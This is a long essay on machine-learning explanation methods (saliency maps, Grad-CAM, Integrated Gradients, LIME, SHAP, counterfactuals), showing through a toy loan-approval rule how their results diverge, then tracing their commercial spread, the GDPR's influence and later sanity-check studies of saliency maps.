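Between 2013 and 2017, computer scientists developed saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and finally counterfactual search. All four are post-hoc explanation methods, but they compute different things, and a very small model is enough to show how much their results can differ.

Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant only if she has a steady income and has missed no payments. Each factor is 1 if she meets the condition and 0 if she doesn't. The model returns 1 (approve) when both factors are 1, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The four possible combinations are equally common among applicants, so the model approves a quarter of them and its average output is 0.25.

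The applicant who wants an explanation fails both tests. Passing only one would change nothing, and passing both would get her the loan. She doesn't know the rule, so she has to work this out from whatever the explanation method gives her.

### Saliency maps

An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "dog". In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on such a score. They first considered a simpler classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, so the size of each weight measures how much its pixel affects the score.

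The score of a deep neural network is far from a weighted sum. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a weighted sum can approximate it, much as a straight line can approximate a short piece of a curve. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Together these derivatives form the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues drew the map by dropping the signs and giving each pixel the largest derivative among its colour channels. This takes one run of backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that developers also use in training.

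A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. The map doesn't show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score. The paper made modest claims for the maps. The bright pixels were expected to lie on the object, and the paper used the maps to locate objects in a public competition. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the paper's network had learned only from image labels, without any marked object positions.

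The gradient is useless for the lender's model. Suppose "steady income" means at least 12 months in the same job, and the model takes in the number of months. Its output changes only at the 12-month line, so the derivative is zero for almost every applicant. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about decision trees, whose output is also constant between thresholds. The refused applicant would see a zero next to each factor and might conclude that neither mattered. The zeros are correct for very small changes, since one more day in her job would make no difference. But an applicant who fails only the income test also gets two zeros, even though a steady job would get her the loan.

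### Three variants of the gradient

Later researchers used the gradient in different ways. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient stops at any ReLU that received a negative input. Guided Backpropagation, a method from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also stops it wherever the gradient coming back is negative, which filters out units that push the score down. As the paper claimed, the resulting pictures are sharper than those from earlier methods, but they no longer show the derivative of the score. The paper calls the result an "imputed" version of the gradient. The added sharpness makes the pictures more plausible, but nothing in the procedure makes them more faithful to the network.

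Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map Aₖ to get one weight αₖ per map. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

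heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In the networks tested in its paper, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells and enlarges it to the size of the image. Unlike a Guided Backpropagation map, the resulting map changes clearly with the class, so it highlights the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog".

Selvaraju and colleagues claimed that Grad-CAM's maps were "more faithful to the underlying model" than earlier ones. To create a reference for comparison, they covered patches of an image one at a time and recorded how much the model's score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM therefore matched the reference better than Guided Backpropagation did, but still only loosely.

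Selvaraju and colleagues also altered an image of a cat and a dog so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the animals, which they took as a sign of robustness. It can also be a reason for concern, because a user would see a convincing map for "cat" even though the network assigned almost no probability to "cat".

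The method did help them find a fault in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

Integrated Gradients addresses the flat regions where the gradient vanishes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their solution is to choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual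 input x:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions sum exactly to the difference between the model's output at x and at x′, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues thought this desirable when the output's numerical value matters, and gave the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data.

The formula needs a model without jumps. A smooth version of the lender's rule could measure each factor on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the two. Our applicant is still at 0 on both. If the baseline is a perfect applicant, with 1 on both, each factor gets −0.5. If the baseline is an applicant with 0.5 on both, each gets −0.125. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero. For this lender, that means another refused applicant, and both factors then get 0. All of these results satisfy completeness,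 so the lender can't use the axioms alone to decide which one to send.

### LIME

LIME dispenses with gradients and needs only to run the model. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, promised to explain "the predictions of any classifier in an interpretable and faithful manner". The procedure has five steps:

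1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as local.
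5. Fit a simple surrogate model to these weighted outputs, usually a weighted sum of at most K parts, and report its weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²

The first term measures how poorly the surrogate g approximates the real model f near the case, and the second penalises g's complexity. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

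For the lender's model, the simplest version fits a weighted sum to the four types of applicant and counts all four equally. The best fit is

g = −0.25 + 0.5 × (steady income) + 0.5 × (no missed payments)

In the real model, a steady income alone would bring our applicant no closer to approval. But the explanation gives each factor a slope of 0.5, so she would naturally think a steady income would take her halfway there.

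The surrogate imitates the model fairly well by the usual measures. It accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the model's output. Its values are −0.25 for applicants who fail both tests, 0.25 for those who fail one and 0.75 for those who pass both, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it reproduces all of the lender's decisions. An applicant who had the whole formula and the cut-off could work out that she needs to pass both tests, but she couldn't work that out from the slopes alone, which are what LIME reports as the explanation.

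The slopes also depend on how local the fit is. Suppose each factor that differs from our applicant's multiplies a case's weight by some number r between 0 and 1. The slope for each factor is then r/(1 + r). With equal weighting, r = 1 and the slope is 0.5. The slope falls to 0.2 when r is a quarter, and approaches zero as r does. The narrowest fit most accurately describes the effect of changing one factor, but its two near-zero slopes don't show that changing both would work.

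In an appendix to their counterfactual paper, Wachter and colleagues used a model with a single variable to show that a local linear explanation depends on the range it is fitted over. They fitted straight lines to a wavy curve around the same point, using wider and wider ranges, and the slope changed sign. For someone who wanted to lower the score to −10, the line fitted over the narrowest range gave an input of −2.5, where the model's actual score was 91.5.

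Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, "there may not be a faithful explanation". They suggested estimating how well the linear surrogate fits and showing the user that estimate. If the lender reported a fit of two-thirds, our applicant would learn that something is missing, but not that the missing part is what she most needs to know.

Their main test of faithfulness used models whose important features they already knew, namely logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words for any product review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find which features a simple model uses, but weaker evidence that it can show how those features work together. An explanation of the lender's rule would score 100% on the same test for naming income and missed payments, whatever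 slopes it gave them. A competing method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues explained that changing a single feature often has no effect on a tree's prediction, which is our applicant's situation.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also uses LIME to find faults in classifiers. One classifier, which separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them on atheism. Even if LIME's weights are inexact, a developer who sees this knows that the classifier will do badly on other texts.

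### SHAP

SHAP uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings.

The calculation starts from the model's average output, which is 0.25 for the lender, and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. If income comes first, the expected output drops to 0 once we know that she has no steady income, and learning about her missed payments changes nothing. Income gets −0.25 and missed payments get 0. If missed payments come first, the numbers swap. SHAP averages over both orders, so each factor gets −0.125.

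With n features there are many more orders, and the general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here S runs through every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change from revealing feature i after the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the lender, S is either empty or contains the one other factor, and each case has a weight of one half.

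Lundberg and Lee did not invent this use of the formula, and they credit several earlier papers with it. Their contribution was to show that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from the features, and that only one such sum has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the contributions and the starting value add up to the model's output. For our applicant, 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.
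- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets a contribution of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other features are, its contribution must not fall.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) called SHAP values a "unified measure of feature importance" and argued that the theorem was a strong reason to use them in every method of this type. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) showed that consistency mattered in practice. It tested the methods then in use for decision trees on a rule much like the lender's, with fever and cough as the two conditions. When the researchers changed the tree so that cough had a larger effect, those methods gave cough less importance. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) traces one such error to considering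 the features in only one order. In the lender's case, this would put all the blame on one factor.

The theorem proves less than the word "unique" suggests. It assumes that an explanation should be a sum of separate contributions, but no two numbers that add up to −0.25 can express the fact that our applicant must pass both tests. Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, based on different axioms, and the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, which is similar to the lender's rule. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley formula splits it equally. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

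Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP agreed with people. They described a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when she has both, and 0 when she has neither. They asked 30 people to divide the score of a patient with both symptoms between the two. SHAP matched the most common answers better than competing methods did. Starting from a healthy patient, the Shapley formula gives each symptom 1 point. Curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, but a reader could easily take the cough's 1 point to mean that curing it would lower the score by 1. The test measured plausibility, on the stated assumption that a good explanation matches what people who understand the model would say. Lundberg and Lee did not ask the participants how the score would change if the patient lost one symptom.

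The full calculation needs the expected output for every possible set of features, of which there are 2ⁿ. With 30 features that is over a billion. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore works with a sample of sets and fits a weighted sum to them, just as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit yields Shapley values if a set with s of the n features known gets the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

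where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. This weight has nothing to do with distance from the case. It is largest for sets with very few or nearly all of the features, and infinite when none or all are known, which forces the contributions to add up to the real output. LIME's surrogate has no such constraint, which is how it could give our applicant an impossible approval score of −0.25.

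### Averaging over what is not known

Before anyone can use the Shapley formula, they have to decide what v(S) means. Most models can't run with some inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other people and averages the outputs. It can choose those people in two ways:

- Observational averaging uses only people who share the applicant's known features. If we know that she has no steady income, the missing payment record comes from others without a steady income.
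- Interventional averaging takes the missing values from the whole population, whatever the applicant's known features are.

In the lender's case the choice makes no difference, because all four types of applicant are equally common and income therefore reveals nothing about missed payments. Real features are usually related. Imagine a second lender whose model looks only at missed payments, in a town where half the people have a steady income and no missed payments and the other half have neither. The average output is 0.5. For someone in the second half, the two versions of SHAP give these contributions:

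| Factor | Does the model use it? | Observational SHAP | Interventional SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady income | No | −0.25 | 0 |
| Missed payments | Yes | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Observational SHAP counts income against the applicant because income predicts the model's output, even though income isn't one of the model's inputs. A refusal letter that cited income because of these numbers would be unfaithful to the model. Interventional SHAP avoids this, but it does so by running the model on combinations of traits that no one in the town has, such as a steady income and missed payments. That does no harm in this example, but a complicated model may give erratic outputs for combinations absent from its training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort Shapley values.

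The interventional version better suits questions about what a model does with its inputs, and the observational version better suits questions about what the inputs reveal about its output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational averages and then, to make the calculation manageable, suggested assuming that the features are independent, which makes it interventional. Günther and colleagues report that people mainly use the interventional version, because it is much easier to estimate, and that the most popular SHAP software implements it. Lundberg and Lee's theorem applies to either version, so SHAP values are unique only after someone has chosen between them. The result also depends on which population supplies the missing values, as Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) point out in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*.

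### Counterfactual search

Wachter and colleagues described their search as a reversal of training. In training, an algorithm holds the cases fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data x until the model returns the output y′ that she wants. The adjusted data x′ solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

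The first term penalizes missing the target, and d measures how far the adjusted data are from the real data. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to the target.

In the lender example, each changed factor counts as a distance of 1, and the total increases by λ if the model still refuses the applicant. Leaving her as she is gives a total of λ, changing one factor gives λ + 1, and changing both gives 2. Changing both gives the lowest total once λ is greater than 2, while changing only one never does. She learns that she would have got the loan with a steady income and no missed payments.

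This rule is flat, so an algorithm that follows gradients would have no direction to move in, but with two yes-or-no factors the lender can try every combination. Wachter and colleagues handled yes-or-no inputs similarly in their tests, fixing each one at one value and then the other and keeping the closest result.

Nearly everything else depends on how one measures distance. They suggested

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

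where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people in the data from the median of feature k. Changes to a feature that varies widely then cost less, and the search tends to alter a few features and leave the rest alone. They showed why this matters with a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. Using raw distances, the search told one student with a grade average of 2.7 that to reach an average prediction he or she would need an 8.4, far beyond any real grade. With the suggested distance, the answer was an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, with the same grades.

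For the black students in Wachter and colleagues' examples, the search for a counterfactual also changed race to white, which showed that the network depended on race. They cautioned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part.

Wachter and colleagues promised only the minimum information that could change the decision, which was less than the inventors of LIME and SHAP promised. They advised offering several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may involve something the person can't change. The method treats features as independent, so it may suggest a higher income without the change of career needed to earn it. They also noted that their search is mathematically the same as the one behind adversarial examples, images with barely visible alterations that make a classifier fail. The search may therefore find a nearby input that flips the decision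 but that no real person could have.

By definition, no change smaller than the nearest counterfactual would alter the decision. Günther and colleagues point out that practical software doesn't guarantee finding the nearest one. It searches near the applicant's data and stops at some point that gets a different decision, so it may miss a smaller change.

### What the refused applicant would conclude

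The four types of method can now explain the lender's decisions side by side, for our applicant and for another who fails only the income test:

| Method | Applicant who fails both tests | Applicant who fails only the income test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 for both factors | 0 for both factors |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | Slope of 0.5 for both factors | Slope of 0.5 for both factors |
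| SHAP | Income −0.125, missed payments −0.125 | Income −0.375, missed payments +0.125 |
| Counterfactual search | Change both | Change income |

The first two rows are the same for both applicants, although only one applicant is a single step from a loan. SHAP gives the two applicants different numbers, but our applicant sees only her own. They look like two separate penalties, so she would reasonably think that removing one would recover half of what she lost.

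Suppose she finds a steady job and applies again. The model's output is still 0 and the lender refuses her again, but her SHAP values change to +0.125 for income and −0.375 for missed payments. In the new explanation, the job counts in her favor and the missed payments count against her three times as much as before, even though her payment record is the same.

All of these numbers are correctly calculated. Both times, SHAP divides the gap between her and the average applicant. But she wants to know what would happen if she changed something, and only the counterfactual answers that, though it doesn't show how she compares with others. Lundberg and Lee knew that a sum of separate contributions leaves out joint effects, and listed estimating those effects as a next step.

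### When the methods are exact

For some models these difficulties disappear. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient returns the true weights, and Günther and colleagues cite a proof that LIME recovers them too. Interventional SHAP gives each feature its weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

On a points scorecard, each of these values is the gap between the applicant's points for a factor and the average applicant's, the same gap that American lenders may use to choose their reasons. The applicant in the earlier example would get −20 for job tenure, −25 for missed payments and −3 for length of credit history. Comparing her with applicants who barely passed would mean taking the averages over that group instead.

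SHAP is also exact for additive models, which pass each feature through its own curve and add up the results. Such a model could penalise a second missed payment more heavily than the first, as long as the penalty didn't depend on income. Each feature's SHAP value is then the height of its curve for this applicant minus the curve's average height. Integrated Gradients gives the height for this applicant minus the height at the baseline. The plain gradient gives only the slope of each curve at the applicant's position, which is correct for small changes but can mislead about large ones.

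However, these explanations are exact only for the score, and applicants care about the verdict. The lender's rule can be written as a scorecard, with one point for a steady income, one for no missed payments and a pass mark of 2. The average applicant has half a point on each factor, so an exact explanation of our applicant's score gives −0.5 to each. A steady income would earn her a full point, but she would still be refused, and she can't foresee this unless the lender also tells her the pass mark.

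## The growth of the explanation industry, 2016–2021

Between 2016 and 2021, explanation methods moved from research papers into commercial software. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung et al., 2024) describes how a niche topic became prominent at every major machine-learning conference within a decade. It cites a count of papers at 12 conferences, in which the number on explainable AI rose exponentially. Machine learning as a whole was also growing very quickly, so the count alone doesn't show that researchers had become more interested in explanation. Showing that would require knowing explainable AI's share of all papers, and linking the growth to the law would also require knowing why people wrote the explainable AI papers.

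### DARPA's programme

DARPA, one large sponsor, had military reasons for funding explanation research. According to XAITK, a collection of software from the agency's Explainable AI programme, DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In its August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA argued that soldiers and analysts would need to understand the autonomous systems they were about to work with. The explanations were for people who use a system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether a flagged activity deserves investigation. Unlike a refused loan applicant, who sees a single decision, an analyst sees many recommendations and can learn over time whether the explanations are any good.

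DARPA suggested three approaches. Researchers could modify deep neural networks to learn more explainable features, develop better interpretable models, such as rule lists, or experiment on a black-box model and infer an approximate explanation from its outputs. DARPA cited LIME as an example of the third approach. It added that software might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such explanations could easily misrepresent how the system actually reached its decision.

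The programme assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) illustrates this with a "notional" graph, meaning one that doesn't plot measured results. Rudin disputed the assumption, and her three-rule alternative to COMPAS is a counterexample. A lender that can get the same accuracy from a scorecard has little need to buy post-hoc explanation software.

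Eleven teams developed explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In the planned experiments, people would do a task using either an explainable system, with full, partial or no explanations, or an ordinary system that could not produce them. The teams could then measure how satisfied users were, how well they did the task and whether they could predict what the system would do next. Users might be satisfied with an unfaithful explanation, but it should often lead them to wrong predictions.

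DARPA's budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for the programme in fiscal year 2018, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request for about $26 million in 2020. Charles River Analytics, a company that led one of the teams, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million.

### From papers to products

The large technology companies packaged the new methods for their customers. Microsoft released a free toolkit called InterpretML in May 2019, and IBM followed in August with AI Explainability 360. Google added Integrated Gradients and Shapley values to its cloud service that November, and Amazon added SHAP to its own in December 2020 as part of SageMaker Clarify. InterpretML could also train additive or nearly additive models, for which feature attributions are exact or nearly exact, while Google's and Amazon's services explained models that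 customers had already built.

Start-ups also began selling explanation software. By 2019 Ankur Taly, one of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, was working at one of them, Fiddler Labs.

Some vendors used the law as a selling point. In a September 2018 press release, *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI*, IBM advertised a service that showed which factors had weighed for and against a decision. IBM said customers could easily retrieve the service's records of a model's performance for compliance purposes, such as complying with the GDPR. Even perfect records would not prevent a company from sending out wrong explanations. Chung and colleagues write that upcoming laws prompted companies to market "half-baked" products of this kind. Advertising shows what sellers thought would persuade customers, but it is weaker evidence of why customers bought.

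Regulators also began to name specific explanation tools. In May 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute. The guidance, which is not a statutory code, describes six types of explanation. Only one, the "rationale", covers the reasons for a decision. The others cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, fairness, safety and performance, and the decision's impact. The guidance tells organisations to consider the risks thoroughly before using a black-box model, and lists LIME and SHAP among the tools that can supplement such a model. It also warns that small changes in how one defines the neighbourhood around a case can produce very different LIME explanations.

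### Who received the explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around thirty of them described how their organisations had used explanations of individual predictions. The most common method was feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, and the most common users were the engineers who had built the models. Engineers received the explanations in five of the eight uses that the paper describes in detail, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators received them in one each. None of the eight gave explanations to the people affected by the decisions.

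Engineers mostly wanted explanations in order to find faults in their models. One company had trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, and heat maps showed that the model relied on the mouth, because people's cheeks rise when they smile. The company could act on this without knowing precisely how the model worked, just as LIME's inventors had done with their newsgroup classifier.

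Organisations said they did not show explanations to customers because some took too long to compute, some could reveal private data, and they often conflicted with what the organisations' own experts believed. One insurer had hoped to show drivers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was slow, and many of the drivers it returned were so unusual that they influenced everybody's premium.

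The interviews also show how organisations judged explanations. One firm that supplied explanations to lenders preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's results did not match human intuition. Its clients' risk analysts checked that the model relied on the features a person would use. Choosing a method this way favours plausible explanations, even though a faithful explanation of a model that relies on something strange will also look strange.

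The paper lists completeness as the criterion for the three uses in which explanations went to loan officers, risk analysts or moderators. An explanation that attributes a decision to the wrong factor can meet this criterion if its numbers add up to the right total. The paper lists faithfulness as the criterion for only one of the eight uses, a smile detector.

These findings come from a small and unusual sample. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry, and about half were academic or non-profit. The GDPR had also been in force for little more than a year. Still, if organisations had adopted these tools mainly to meet the duty to inform people about automated decisions, at least a few of the explanations would probably have reached those people.

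### How much the law caused

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the claim that the GDPR created these tools:

| Date | Law and legal debate | Methods and funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | The European Parliament proposes a right to explanation | Saliency maps |
| 2015 | | DARPA formulates its programme |
| February 2016 | | LIME |
| April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR | |
| August 2016 | | DARPA calls for proposals |
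| 2017 | Scholars dispute whether the right exists | Integrated Gradients, SHAP, counterfactual explanations |
| May 2018 | The GDPR takes effect | |
| 2019–2020 | British guidance on explaining AI decisions | Toolkits from Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon |

Saliency maps and LIME predate the final GDPR. Their inventors could have known about the Parliament's draft, or about the notices American lenders had been sending since the 1970s, but they gave other reasons for their work. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to see what image classifiers had learned, and Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help users judge whether to trust a model. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, designed counterfactual explanations in response to the GDPR and named the law in their paper's full title.

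Deep learning's success probably drove both the development of explanation tools and some of the legal concern about automated decisions. DARPA described the problem of explainability as partly a result of AI's progress, because early systems could print out their chain of inferences but the more effective systems that replaced them could not. As models improved, organisations also had more reason to use them for decisions about people, which gave legislators more to worry about. Explanation software and explanation duties could therefore have spread at the same time even if neither had much effect on the other.

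Even if many papers cited the GDPR as their motive, that would be weak evidence that the law had caused the research, because researchers often mention a law to show that a topic matters. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, quote Articles 13 to 15 in their introduction, so a count might well include their paper, although they found that explanations were mostly used for debugging. If very few papers cited the GDPR, that would be fairly good evidence that it had not caused the research.

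There is better evidence of legal demand in finance, though much of it concerns the regulation of banks' use of models rather than duties to explain decisions. The study's other interviews were with about twenty data scientists whose organisations did not yet use explanation tools. They most wanted help with debugging, but some also needed to satisfy current or coming regulations, and one company wanted to give customers the reasons for its underwriting decisions. Those at financial firms said regulation required every model to pass an internal audit. They cited SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models, under which banks should check that a model is conceptually sound. An explanation produced for that purpose goes to the bank's own risk and legal teams. Fiddler Labs led these interviews and asked people about their "pain points" and then whether explainability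 would help, so the answers may overstate the demand.

The GDPR probably added to existing demand and gave vendors a reason to advertise. Afroogh and colleagues' phrase "a compliance necessity" is too strong for the years up to 2019. Measuring the law's effect would take a comparison of spending on these tools inside and outside the EU before and after May 2018, or purchasing documents showing why companies bought them.

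### Symbolic compliance

Even if engineers were the first users, companies could later have adopted the same tools mainly to look compliant. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happens in American employment law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). Her account has four steps:

1. A legislature passes a vague duty. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply.
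2. Employers respond with visible measures, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these measures to other employers.
3. People come to regard the measures as compliance in themselves, whether or not they reduce discrimination.
4. Judges accept the measures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, without examining how well they work.

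By the end of this process, the organisations that the law was meant to control have largely decided what it requires. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) and found, in a sample of 1,024 federal rulings from 1965 to 1999, that judges deferred more to organisations' compliance measures as time went on. Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that privacy law was developing in the same way. Companies met broad duties with impact assessments, training and audits, often with the help of outside vendors, and regulators risked mistaking the paperwork for protection.

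The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" was vague enough for scholars to disagree about whether it covered individual decisions at all. A company can adopt post-hoc explanation software with little disruption because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, the software doesn't limit the model's complexity or require anyone to disclose the model. They add that if the company picked whichever explanation suited it best, outsiders could not detect it.

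There is little evidence for the third step. Bhatt and colleagues report that explainability sometimes became "a checkbox", but they were describing executives who wanted to honour their companies' own AI principles. Measures also need an audience to work as symbols, and most of the explanations in the study stayed inside the organizations that produced them.

The fourth step would require a court or regulator to accept a list of SHAP values as meaningful information without asking whether it matched the model. The British guidance stops well short of that, since it presents the tools with warnings. Edelman's account would gain strong support if regulators closed complaints as soon as a company produced any explanation. It would be weakened if companies dropped methods that failed tests of faithfulness, or if refused applicants regularly used explanations to get errors corrected.

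Other scholars think vague duties can improve what companies do. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers said that the Federal Trade Commission's open-ended enforcement had pushed their companies to consider what customers expected as well as follow set procedures. Selbst and Powles had a similar hope for the GDPR when they argued against a rigid rule on the form of explanations. On this view, a duty without a fixed method lets companies replace bad tools as researchers find faults in them. That depends on someone checking the explanations, which the people who receive them usually can't do.

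Precise rules don't prevent box-ticking either. Some American lenders had ticked the closest reason on the Federal Reserve's form, but an examiner could catch them by comparing the form with the scorecard. With a black-box model, an examiner would need a reliable way to test the explanation before making the same comparison.

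## Tests of saliency maps, 2017 onwards

In 2017, researchers began publishing tests in which they predicted how a faithful saliency map would respond to a change in, for example, the image or the network's weights, and checked whether a method's map responded that way. They used this approach because they had no correct map to compare the method's output with. Several popular methods failed, but later work found faults in some of the tests.

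### Shifting every pixel

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues built two networks that always gave the same answers as each other. The first read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, with 98.3% accuracy, using pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second took in the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It had the same weights as the first and differed only in the constants in its first layer, which the researchers adjusted to cancel the subtraction. A faithful saliency method should draw the same map for both networks.

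The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave the same explanation after the shift. A common variant, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, did not. Suppose a network takes a single pixel as input and its score is twice the pixel's brightness. At a brightness of 0.75, the score is 1.5 and the variant gives the pixel a contribution of 1.5. The shift lowers the pixel's value to −0.25, and the network adds a constant 2 to keep the score at 1.5. The variant now gives the pixel a contribution of −0.5, so a pixel that counted in favour of the digit appears to count against it.

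Integrated Gradients passed the uniform-shift test with a black image as its baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros, because zero represents black in one network's inputs and white in the other's. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead, the checkerboard appeared in the maps with either baseline, even though the network cancelled it out before using the image.

### Randomising the network

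The best-known test changes the network itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took the network's weights, which store everything it has learned, and replaced them with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned was left. After each step they drew the map again and compared it with the original. Their largest model, randomised in 17 steps, was Inception v3, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also tested small networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing.

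In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and it still highlighted most of the digit for a network trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, and its maps also stayed the same when the weights changed.

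When the researchers kept the plus and minus signs in the Integrated Gradients map, its ranking of pixels lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But the map stayed similar if they ignored the signs, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation. Someone looking at the unsigned map could easily take it for a legitimate explanation.

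A saliency map that does not depend on a model's weights cannot explain the model, because the weights distinguish it from others with the same architecture. A network that recognises birds and one with random weights compute different functions, so the same map cannot accurately describe both. Nor could the map help an engineer find a fault in the trained network's weights, since it would look the same without the fault. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about labels with a medical example. If explanations stay the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, they do not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

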